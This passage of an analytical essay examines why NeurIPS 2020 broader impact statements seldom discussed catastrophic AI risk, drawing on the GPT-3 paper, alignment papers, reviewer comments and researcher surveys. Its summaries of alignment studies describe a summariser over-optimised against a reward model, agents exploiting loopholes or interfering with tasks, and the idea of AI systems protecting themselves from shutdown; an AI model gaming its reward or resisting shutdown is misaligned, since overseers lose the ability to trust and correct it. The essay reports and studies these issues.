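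One team, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), answered most of the questions that the caveats leave open. Their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write short news articles that people found hard to distinguish from human ones. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. Its impact statement is about 25 times as long as the average, so lack of space can't explain anything missing from it.

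The team wrote that they focused on harms to encourage others to study them, not because they thought the harms necessarily outweighed the benefits. They began with misuse and borrowed their method from computer security, where analysts judge a risk by combining the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do. Their list of possible misuses includes misinformation, spam, phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), abuse of legal and government processes, fraudulent student essays, and invented stories to win a victim's trust. All of these require convincing text, which a good language model makes easier to write.

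They then considered who might misuse the model. To assess criminals of low or middling skill, they monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. They found much discussion of misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, the previous model, in spring 2019, but fewer experiments and no successful misuse since then. The discussion also rose and fell with media coverage. To assess well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones, they consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. The analysts thought that language models might not yet be worth a serious investment, partly because methods for controlling the models' output were at a very early stage.

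The team also gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the other 1%. Its operator still has to pay someone to catch the nonsense, which limits how many posts the bot can produce. The team concluded that misuse by less skilled actors was not an immediate threat, but expected researchers to build models consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors.

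This is far more useful than a one-line caveat because it names the actors, gives evidence about what they were doing, and describes what would have to change for the danger to grow. But of the two halves of the security formula, the team covered only likelihood in any depth. They explained why a misinformation campaign was unlikely in 2020, but did not estimate how many people it could reach or say whether the worst case was a few thousand annoyed people or a stolen election.

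The longest part of the statement is about bias. The team tested 388 occupations and found that the model was more likely to follow 83% of them with a male word than a female one. They also found that it associated "violent" and "terrorism" with Islam more than with other religions. In a short passage on energy, they estimated that generating 100 pages of text uses around 0.4 kilowatt-hours. Brown and colleagues wrote nothing in the statement about mass deaths, societal collapse or people losing control of AI.

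"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, came closest to discussing loss of control outside its impact statement, in a section on the model's technical limits. It said that useful language systems "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions, and suggested learning the goals from people. Goal-directed systems are the ones that worry people who fear a loss of control. The paper presented this as a promising direction for research and did not return to it when discussing harms.

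In the reviews that NeurIPS published for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), none of the four reviewers raised long-term or catastrophic risk or called its absence from the impact statement a flaw. All four commented on the impact discussion and liked it. One thought the section could have made a great paper by itself and called the analysis of misuse "comprehensive". Another wanted more of it in the main text. A third complained that the media were treating GPT-3 as general artificial intelligence and asked for a more modest tone. Four reviewers are a small sample, but they were judging the longest statement of the year.

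### What alignment researchers wrote

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, which can differ from what they specified. It matters for chatbots and recommendation systems, but many people who fear an AI catastrophe also consider it the central problem, because a very capable system with the wrong goal might be hard to stop. Impact statements in alignment papers are therefore a good place to look for open discussion of catastrophe.

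*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also from OpenAI, comes closest. The researchers showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the answers, then trained a summariser to earn high scores from it. This improved the summaries up to a point. When the researchers optimised the summariser harder for the score, people liked the results less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people thought were worse.

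Their impact discussion, which runs to about 500 words in the paper's 2022 revision, distinguishes the short term from the long term, as very few authors did. In the short term, they hoped the technique would help with problems such as clickbait on YouTube. In the long term, they expected it to become harder to ensure that more capable systems behave safely, because mistakes might be harder to spot and "the consequences will be more severe". They did not specify how severe. They contrasted an inaccurate news summary, which is easy to notice and does little damage, with a car that learns to drive by imitating people, which could kill someone in a crash but is far from a catastrophic risk.

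The same authors wrote that someone could misuse the technique to make a language model better at manipulating people's beliefs, to make people dependent on the technology, or to produce large amounts of abuse aimed at particular individuals. They acknowledged that there were few obvious solutions. They also warned of significant job losses and "large-scale unemployment". They did not say who was likely to misuse the technique or estimate the probability of these harms.

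*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), from the 2020 conference, studied a more general version of the summariser's failure. In its model, a person cares about many features of the world but can include only some of them in the goal of a powerful robot. Because resources are limited, the robot may have to reduce one feature to increase another, and it has no reason to spare the features its goal omits. If the process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level.

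The main theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, no feature can grow or shrink without limit while the person stays above a given level of well-being, and at least one feature omitted from the robot's goal must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, any incomplete goal leads to disaster from the person's point of view if the robot pursues it for long enough.

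They illustrated this with a recommendation system that has four equally valued features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each feature at 5. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement would raise each of those to about 7.1 and push the other two as low as they can go. If that minimum is zero, the total drops to about 14.1.

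*Consequences of Misaligned AI* cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two well-known books on AI escaping human control, in its introduction and literature review. Its five-sentence impact statement is much milder. In it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote that the consequences of badly specified goals grow as AI systems become more capable, and gave clickbait and misinformation as the example. The rest covers their proposed remedies. Nothing in the paper's theorem limits the loss to clickbait, and Bostrom and Russell had much worse in mind. The statement also mentions no way their paper could do harm, though that may be reasonable for a proof about a simplified robot.

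*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made a general argument of this kind, and NeurIPS published its reviews. One reviewer "fundamentally" disagreed with the setup because it assumed an AI system that could perform arbitrary tasks, which did not exist and perhaps never would. This reviewer raised the score after the authors offered to reframe the paper around a near-term problem. Another welcomed the extra near-term examples but did not think the conference should require them, adding that "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too". The reviews don't show whether the authors also changed the impact statement.

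*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) has the sharpest contrast between its argument and the harms it lists. The paper proposes a way to stop an AI agent from doing damage that its goal doesn't mention, such as smashing a vase that stands on the shortest route. The researchers gave the agent an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, since breaking the vase would make some of them impossible. But in a simulated sushi restaurant, this reward led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it. The researchers solved this by comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In these small test worlds, the ordinary agent broke the vase, while the exact version of the method avoided both the damage and the interference.

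The paper's examples involved vases and sushi, but the authors discussed advanced AI in their impact statement. They wrote that more capable systems will be better at finding loopholes in their instructions, and that the problem "is likely to get worse". The negative effects they listed for their own work were the energy used by extra computing and some gaps in the theory that could lead to "unexpected issues". This is a reasonable reading of the instructions, since the call for papers asked about the impact of the work and the work was meant to reduce the danger. But it means that the larger danger appears as a reason for doing the research and not among its possible harms, so a reader who collected only the negative consequences that authors attributed to their papers would miss it.

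Sorting the four statements by kind of risk gives the following result.

| Paper | Catastrophic or existential risk | Long-term risk | Misuse at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | No | Yes, models that malicious actors can steer | Yes, chiefly misinformation |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Not explicitly, only "more severe" consequences | Yes, mistakes that are harder to spot | Partly, manipulation of beliefs |
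| *Consequences of Misaligned AI* | No | Yes, badly specified goals | No |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* | No | Yes, exploited loopholes | No |

All four statements raise a long-term risk, but none explicitly describes a catastrophe. A reader who already worries about advanced AI can easily see a catastrophe behind "more severe" or "likely to get worse", though the same words could also mean worse recommendations and more car accidents. A search for "catastrophe", "existential" or "extinction" would find none of the four. The three on alignment all contain "more capable", so that phrase is worth adding to a search of the full set.

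Four papers are too few to represent the whole conference, and other authors may have been blunter. Still, researchers were also cautious outside impact statements. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 research agenda on extinction from AI, opens by noting that this was "not a topic explicitly discussed at length in any technical research agenda" its authors knew of. Researchers write agendas to explain why a problem matters, and an agenda gives them far more room to do so than a paragraph at the end of a conference paper.

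## How the question and the time spent on it narrowed the answers

Most authors in 2020 probably wrote their broader impact statement last, with the experiments finished and the deadline near. The organisers announced the requirement in February for papers due in June, and Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed that authors mostly looked back on completed work. An author had to interpret the instruction, decide how far ahead to look, think of some harms and write them up. They could leave out a large, distant harm at any of these steps, even if they believed in it and had nothing to gain by omitting it.

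### The word "foreseeable"

The call for papers asked for "future societal consequences", whether or not they were foreseeable. The organisers introduced the limit in a sentence they offered for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". "Foreseeable" can mean that someone could imagine a thing happening, or that someone could predict it with some confidence. A century ago, playwrights and novelists were already imagining machines that overthrow people, so imagining a catastrophe takes no special knowledge. Under the second meaning, hardly any long-run effect of a paper on a new optimisation algorithm, including a catastrophe, would count as foreseeable.

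Some authors applied the stricter meaning. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a team who admitted that using their work on real data could raise ethical questions, but called this "an indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect". Prunkl and colleagues also call it notoriously difficult to foresee the uses of basic research, especially in machine learning, where one technique can have very many applications. An author has to guess both the application and its effect on society. Every claimed benefit depends on the same two guesses, yet some authors who ruled out harms on these grounds still described benefits.

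Theorists read the instruction in opposite ways. In 27 of the 300 statements, authors ruled out foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because the work was theoretical. In another 30, authors said their work was theoretical but still described possible effects, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information.

Some authors opted out by copying the nine-word sentence the organisers had approved, without giving a reason. Opt-outs can't explain much of the lack of statements about catastrophic risk, because Ashurst and colleagues classed only 185 of the 1,898 statements as opt-outs of any kind. If all those authors had written full statements and 2% of them had discussed catastrophic risk, which is probably a generous rate, there would have been about four more statements that did so.

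Another piece of official wording, in the template authors used to format their papers, may have mattered more. There, the organisers suggested four points to cover: who might benefit from the research, who might be put at a disadvantage by it, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method exploited biases in the data. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors followed these points closely. Some statements in the sample of 300 also echo the wording. One team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research" and another that they "do not leverage biases in the data".

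Two of the organisers' four suggested points concerned failure and bias, and robustness and bias were among the three most common themes in the sample. This is only weak evidence that the suggestions influenced what authors wrote, because both themes were already popular research topics, and authors also wrote about jobs and the environment without any such prompt. None of the points concerned the worst possible outcome or the effects of the field as a whole, so an author could cover all four without discussing either.

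### How far ahead to look

The organisers didn't say how far ahead the statements should look, so authors chose their own limits, usually without stating them. *Adaptive Reduced Rank Regression*, a paper on a statistical method, set the six-month limit that Ashurst and colleagues found. Six months after the June deadline was December, when the conference met, and hardly anyone would have had time to build a product on the method by then.

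Any risk that builds up over time is smaller over a short horizon. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% over the next twenty years, spread evenly, the chance in the next six months would be only 0.025%. Most people who worry about such a catastrophe would put the six-month figure even lower, because they expect it to come from later, more capable systems. A six-month limit affects bias much less, because a biased system can treat someone unfairly on its first day in use.

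Some authors still limit their formal answers to the near future. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), a paper on AI systems that learn to make and reuse tools, the authors answered the checklist question on societal impact by saying they did "not anticipate any immediate societal impact or harms", but referred readers to another section on possible future risks and on precautions for research into self-improving systems. Authors who give such answers may therefore have thought much further ahead, which anyone who reads only the formal answers will miss.

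### The problem of the single paper

The organisers asked authors about the impact of "their work", and some took this to mean only what their paper added to the effects of research already published. One author, quoted by Ashurst and colleagues, expected any impacts or ethical aspects to be "well understood by now". In a statement from the sample of 300, Biggs and colleagues wrote that their method improved on existing ones but "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning". They concluded that it was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available.

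Both arguments are reasonable for one paper, but a field's papers can together cause a great deal of harm even if each causes almost none.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the 1,898 papers together raised the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Nobody has measured any such figure, and the true one could be zero, or negative if the papers that made AI systems safer outweighed the rest. In the example, the average paper's share is

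0.01 ÷ 1,898 ≈ 0.0000053

or about five in a million. Any author could call that negligible. If they all did, none of the 1,898 statements would mention the danger, and the full percentage point would still be there.

Whether a chance of five in a million is negligible depends on the size of the harm. If the hypothetical catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the average paper's share is about 530 expected deaths. No author would leave 530 certain deaths out of an impact statement. Some people reject equating a tiny chance of an enormous harm with a smaller certain one, but an author who considers only the probability ignores how large the harm would be.

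The average also obscures differences between papers, whose shares of the risk are surely unequal. If ten papers in the example accounted for half of the added risk, each of the ten would add 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, while the other 1,888 would each add less than three in a million. "Negligible" would then be a fair description for nearly every paper but badly wrong for those ten. The GPT-3 team might have suspected that its paper was among them. Most of the other teams could not have known in June 2020 whether theirs was, and an author who assumes that a paper is ordinary will usually be right.

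The shares also don't have to add up to the total. If the danger arises only when someone combines five particular papers, withholding any one of them would prevent it, so each of the five makes the full percentage point of difference. If three teams publish the same idea in the same year, withholding one paper changes nothing, and each team can truthfully say that its own paper made no difference, although the idea did. Biggs and colleagues made a similar argument. It is a fair account of what one paper changed, but it doesn't address where the research is heading.

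### Small shares that authors did mention

Authors mentioned energy in their statements, so contributing only a tiny share of a harm was not enough to keep it out. A project that emitted five tonnes of carbon dioxide would account for about one part in seven billion of the world's yearly emissions, which are around 35 billion tonnes. One team still reported that the carbon footprint of its approach "remains low compared to many deep approaches", so it seems to have thought even a small footprint was worth mentioning.

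Bias is also cumulative, because each unfair system adds a little to existing inequality. One team in the sample warned that genetic risk scores work best for people of European ancestry and could therefore widen health differences between groups.

Energy use and bias are easier to assess than catastrophic risk because an author can detect them in a single project. The author can measure how much electricity a training run used and test whether a model works worse for some people. No measurement of one paper would reveal how much it contributes to a catastrophe that depends on later work by other people.

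But authors also listed harms that nobody could measure in a single project. One team wrote of the whole field that "unemployment may increase due to the increased automation enabled by the deep learning". In only two sentences, Zhou and colleagues wrote that any reinforcement learning method, in which a program learns by trial and error, might have military uses, and added, "Our work is no exception." They treated a danger common to the field as a reason to mention it, while Biggs and colleagues argued the opposite.

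So the single-paper problem gave authors a respectable reason to omit a harm, but they could still discuss it. Those who ignored the problem mostly wrote about harms familiar to anyone who followed the news.

### An hour or two for the statement

In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, the vast majority of respondents spent less than two hours on the statement and, according to Ashurst and colleagues, just under half spent less than one. About 16% looked for help beyond their co-authors. That is six people if the percentage refers only to the 37 respondents who had submitted a paper, as it seems to.

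Almost half of the survey respondents said that the statement had not been challenging to write. One admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it", and others saw it as a "bureaucratic constraint". Haste did not appear to hurt their chances, since most of those who spent under an hour on the statement had their papers accepted. People who resented the requirement may have been more or less likely to answer the survey, so the exact shares mean little, but the short times reported are consistent with how short the statements were.

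An hour is enough to write down harms that an author already has in mind, but not to explore an unfamiliar literature. A credible sentence about catastrophe takes much longer to write than one about bias, because the author has to find a plausible route from the method to the disaster and some research to support it.

When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents chose examples of impact statements. The organisers had linked to a 2019 paper on using speech recognition software to generate song lyrics from non-speech sounds. It was a sensible model for a short statement, but it was unlikely to lead authors looking for ideas to consider the collapse of society.

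Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, however. The GPT-3 team clearly spent far longer on their statement and still did not discuss catastrophe. With more time, most authors would probably have written better paragraphs about the same harms.

### How computer scientists anticipate harm

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI. All 20 did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, so they had less excuse than theorists for ignoring its effects. All of them thought researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some.

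None looked for such consequences proactively. They thought about them when a funder, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the subject, and four said they spent none. One PhD student thought that impact statements make researchers consider society while writing up a study rather than while designing it.

The interviewees' reasons for not worrying resemble the single-paper problem. A PhD student who worked on language processing was not very concerned about misuse at scale because anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news "probably wouldn't even have used our model". The same student had worked on a computer vision project that ended up making it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. Nearly all the interviewees saw their research as an early step that could do real harm only through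 future work, but none could say at what stage someone should start looking for that harm. If every team leaves this to the next one, nobody may look until the technology is in use.

Researchers can also misjudge how widely their work will be used, even over a few weeks. One team put a prototype online, expecting few people to try it, and received more than a million inputs from users trying to make it fail.

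Interviewees often assumed that someone else was checking. PhD students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while three faculty members believed that ethics courses had prepared the students. Five interviewees relied on university ethics boards, although US rules forbid those boards from considering effects on society at large. No interviewee had used existing tools for brainstorming a technology's effects, such as prompt cards.

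Do and colleagues connect some of this to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1936 listed reasons people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. One was the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone cares so much about the intended result that they don't consider other consequences. This fits a researcher facing a conference deadline, who may overlook a danger without wanting to hide it.

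Several interviewees thought that good intentions made harm less likely. One professor whose research aimed to reduce an existing problem said that it made no sense to worry about negative consequences. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes a different view at a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, whose organisers encouraged authors that year to add an "adverse impact statement". They argued that people who study ethical problems should consider the harms of their own work too. The assumption that good intentions make harm less likely may explain why alignment researchers at NeurIPS treated the danger from advanced AI as a reason for their research and rarely asked whether the research might add to it.

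The 20 interviewees are too few to give reliable percentages for the field, and the study did not focus on catastrophic risk. But it shows that researchers can sincerely consider a question important and still not think about it until a form requires them to, so the form's wording strongly influences what they write.

### The nanoscience risk registers

Computer scientists had little practice answering a question as broad as the one NeurIPS asked. Prunkl and colleagues, who compare the requirement with three others, call effects narrow if they come from the research process itself, such as harm to a volunteer in an experiment. Broad effects include later uses of the results.

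| Who asks | Research covered | Effects | Good or bad | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS in 2020 | All but very theoretical work | Broad | Both | After the research |
| University ethics boards | Work with human subjects | Narrow | Both | Before |
| Some other computing conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | After |
| Research funders | All | Broad | Mainly good | Before |

Authors' experience with ethics boards would have been about protecting participants, and their experience with grant applications about advertising benefits. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some authors mistook the NeurIPS requirement for the kind that funders use. Even narrow questions are hard to answer, since ethics boards often reach different conclusions about the same risks.

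The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) was the British funder that asked nanoscientists about broad harms. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, report that it did so as a pilot, in a call for proposals on nanoscience for capturing and using carbon dioxide. Applicants listed the risks in a register and, according to a workshop summary by EPSRC (2010), had to judge how serious and how uncertain each was. Peer reviewers read the registers, and the funding panel used them as a secondary criterion.

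Laboratory risks filled most of the registers. These were dangers to the applicants' own health from nanoparticles, which the applicants could identify and manage with reasonable certainty. The applicants named few effects on the wider environment and none on future society, although the call combined nanoscience with large-scale intervention in the climate, and the wider effects of both fields were known to be very uncertain.

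The pilot avoided several weaknesses of the NeurIPS requirement. Applicants answered before they did the research, the question was specifically about risks, and the answers had consequences. Applicants still left out the large and distant effects, so late timing and low stakes can't be the only reasons these effects are missing from NeurIPS statements. The comparison is limited, because applicants competing for money have a reason to list only risks they can control.

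Some applicants did better. They had brought in colleagues from outside engineering and nanoscience, and planned to look for new effects as the research went on instead of trying to predict them all at the start. These teams may have already cared more about the subject, so their success doesn't prove that adding a social scientist would improve any team's answers. It does suggest that more NeurIPS submitters could have benefited from outside help, which only six sought.

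At the workshop in April 2010, delegates agreed that researchers should do this kind of assessment for a whole programme and not for each project. One suggestion was to start a linked project six months after the main ones, in which members of those projects and people from other disciplines would study benefits and risks across all of them. This would largely solve the single-paper problem, because someone would be responsible for asking what the projects might do together. A NeurIPS equivalent would be one assessment covering, say, all 183 of the 2020 papers on reinforcement learning and planning. In October 2013, EPSRC published a policy on responsible innovation, which *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* treats as a milestone for the idea.

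The same reasoning about small shares appeared in another part of nanoscience. For *Just Carbon* (2018), Arvidsson, Boholm and colleagues interviewed researchers who worked with graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and university advisers who help bring it to market. The most common view was that graphene posed no risk, partly because people made and used so little of it. The amount may be small in a laboratory, or even worldwide in a given year, but both groups were working to increase it.

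### How much the task explains

Job losses are a rough comparison for catastrophe because they too are remote from any one paper, result from the field as a whole and are hard to trace to an author. Work and employment came up in 6.3% of the sample, counting benefits as well as harms, while privacy, which authors can more easily connect to a particular method, came up in 19.3%. The design of the task could plausibly explain that gap. But catastrophic risk probably came up in no more than about 2% of statements, and perhaps in far fewer, so the drop from 6% to that level needs a further explanation.

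Some of the further drop may be due to the task, since a catastrophe is less certain than job losses and probably more distant. An author with a narrow method, an hour to spare and a template that suggested four other points could easily have left catastrophe out without disbelieving in it or wanting to hide it. That description probably fits most of the 1,898 papers, though it does not fit authors who had already decided to write about the dangers of the whole field and then chose unemployment or military use.

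## Belief, career and employer as reasons for silence

An author who warned of mass unemployment but not of mass death may have thought mass death far-fetched. Another may have taken it seriously but left it out for fear of annoying an employer or looking foolish to colleagues. Their statements would read the same, so to tell them apart we need to know what researchers said they believed when their answers would not be published under their names.

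### What conference authors told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with the earlier ones. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went only to NeurIPS and ICML authors, so they reached roughly the population that wrote the 2020 statements.

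| Round | Authors invited | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 259 to the main forecasting question | Somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

For the figures in the last column, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of these people gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

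AI Impacts also asked directly how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings. The median answer was 5% when the cause was "future AI advances", 5% when the outcome had to occur within 100 years, and 10% when the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

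None of these rounds took place in 2020. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts warns that the team reworded many questions, which makes much of the data hard to compare. Since the median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, it was probably about the same when authors wrote their statements. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the 2024 round's results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 survey as its measure of researchers' views.

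Disbelief alone is unlikely to explain the silence. Of the 559 people who answered the question about outcomes in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. Even if everyone who ignored the survey thought there was no danger, that is about 268 people, or 6% of the roughly 4,271 authors contacted. If 6% of the 2020 papers had such an author, that would be about 120 papers, and probably more, because most papers have several authors. Probably no more than a few dozen statements raised catastrophe. So unless many respondents gave numbers they didn't mean, some people who took the danger seriously wrote a statement without mentioning it.

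### Surveys that rank the danger low

A probability of 5% doesn't show how much a person worries about something. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and they analysed 4,260 responses, equal to 4% of the invitations. The response rate they report, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the survey.

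O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common concern, appearing in 10.6% of them. Existential risk appeared in 3.4%, and alignment and control, which was a separate category, in 4.0%. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that public debate exaggerates how much researchers worry about extinction.

That conclusion doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The low figure for existential risk also looks less unusual beside the figures for other harms, because the answers were spread over about 50 categories. The table compares the answers with the themes in the 300 statements from 2020 that Nanayakkara and colleagues read.

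| Subject | Named as top worry, 2024 | Raised in 2020 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 6% |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Bias | 4.5% | 24% |
| Privacy | 4.0% | 19.3% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Probably 2% or less |
| Environment | 1.3% | 10% |

Few people named bias, privacy or the environment as their greatest worry, but many authors mentioned them in statements, presumably because an author can connect them to a particular project. Misinformation and jobs are fairer comparisons for catastrophe, since both depend on what the whole field does. If authors had raised existential risk as often relative to misinformation and jobs as respondents did in 2024, it would have appeared in 2 to 3% of statements, or roughly 45 to 55 of them.

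This calculation is rough because the survey came after ChatGPT and a year of headlines about extinction, and its respondents could name only one worry, while the statements covered benefits as well as harms. Still, the expected figure of about 50 is not far above a few dozen. If a full search of the statements found 30 that discuss catastrophe, researchers' ordinary priorities would explain most of their silence, but if it found only five, fear of employers or colleagues would be a much more plausible part of the explanation.

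Other surveys also suggest that researchers' opinions don't divide neatly into belief and disbelief. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. An author who holds both views could approve of research on catastrophic risks but see no reason to mention those risks in a paper on regression.

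Field also found that many respondents didn't know the main arguments. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Many people who fear advanced AI rely on this idea, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as protecting themselves from being switched off. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain them better, though people who already consider the danger silly may equally avoid reading about it. Either way, some authors in 2020 probably felt vaguely uneasy about advanced AI but had no argument they could have put in a paper.

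O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. An author who thought so in 2020 had a sincere reason to leave out dangers from it. But they also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

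### From a survey answer to a statement

People who answer surveys about the future of AI may differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from one AI Impacts had asked researchers. The audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The wording and the date also differed, but people who attend an event about a danger are likely to think it serious.

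AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents $50. Only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts points out that among those who had thought about the subject little or hardly at all, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%, which is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure.

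Sceptics' refusal to take part could still have biased the survey towards concern about AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined, complaining in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. The survey therefore has relatively few company and senior researchers, whose opinions would best test whether employers or careers kept authors quiet.

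Answers also shift with the wording. People asked about extinction from loss of control gave a higher median than people asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from a study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that nobody would round a one-in-a-million guess to 5%, and that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

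That is a fair reply, but typing "5%" takes only a few seconds. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. An author who wanted to put extinction in an impact statement would have needed a mechanism that began with the paper's method, and many of the people who typed "5%" probably didn't have one.

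Respondents were also giving their opinion of AI as a whole. Someone can think that the field has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and that their own paper adds practically nothing to that risk. This is the single-paper problem again. In both 2016 and 2022, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. An author who shared that view and looked ten years ahead would have seen catastrophe as a real risk that fell outside that period. A survey would have to ask authors about their own papers to find out whether they held back, and neither AI Impacts nor O'Donovan and colleagues did so.

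### What an employer had to lose

Prunkl and colleagues suggested in early 2021 that institutional and social pressure would lead authors to stress the benefits of their work. Authors might then name only minor risks, or risks that didn't threaten their own interests or their organisation's. The pressure could be strongest in companies, which may want to protect their business or avoid legal liability. Prunkl and colleagues also warn of motivated reasoning, in which people accept weak arguments for what they would like to be true. A researcher who has spent years on a method has a motive to believe it is harmless, and so could leave out risks without lying.

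If employers kept authors quiet about impact, company authors should have written less about it than university authors. Ashurst and colleagues sorted all 1,898 papers by author affiliation and counted how often authors in each group opted out of discussing impact.

| Authors' affiliations | Papers | Share of all papers | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 1,163 | 61% | 11% |
| Universities and companies | 613 | 32% | 9% |
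| Companies only | 122 | 6% | 7% |

Company papers opted out less often than university papers, but this is only weak evidence against this explanation. Eight company papers opted out, compared with about 13 expected at the university rate, and a difference of five could easily be chance. University authors presumably also wrote more of the pure theory papers, where opting out was most common.

Opting out is a poor measure of corporate caution, because a company that wants to avoid trouble may prefer a bland paragraph to a conspicuous "not applicable". The content of the statements is a better guide. Ashurst and colleagues found the common themes fairly consistent across types of affiliation, so company authors apparently wrote about privacy and fairness much as university authors did. This is some evidence against the idea that employers steered authors away from topics that threatened their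 business. Google had an author on 13% of the papers and sells advertising that relies on personal data, so privacy was a more sensitive subject for it than extinction. Discussing extinction threatened no product on sale in 2020. However, a sentence about mass deaths in a company's paper would have been bad publicity, and a cautious lawyer might have cut it for that reason.

Comparing companies with universities also can't detect pressure that affects both, because the table would look much as it does if everyone had been equally careful. A third of the papers had authors from both, and Ashurst and colleagues expect industry's incentives to influence many academics through such collaborations. Doctoral students may hope for a job at one of these companies.

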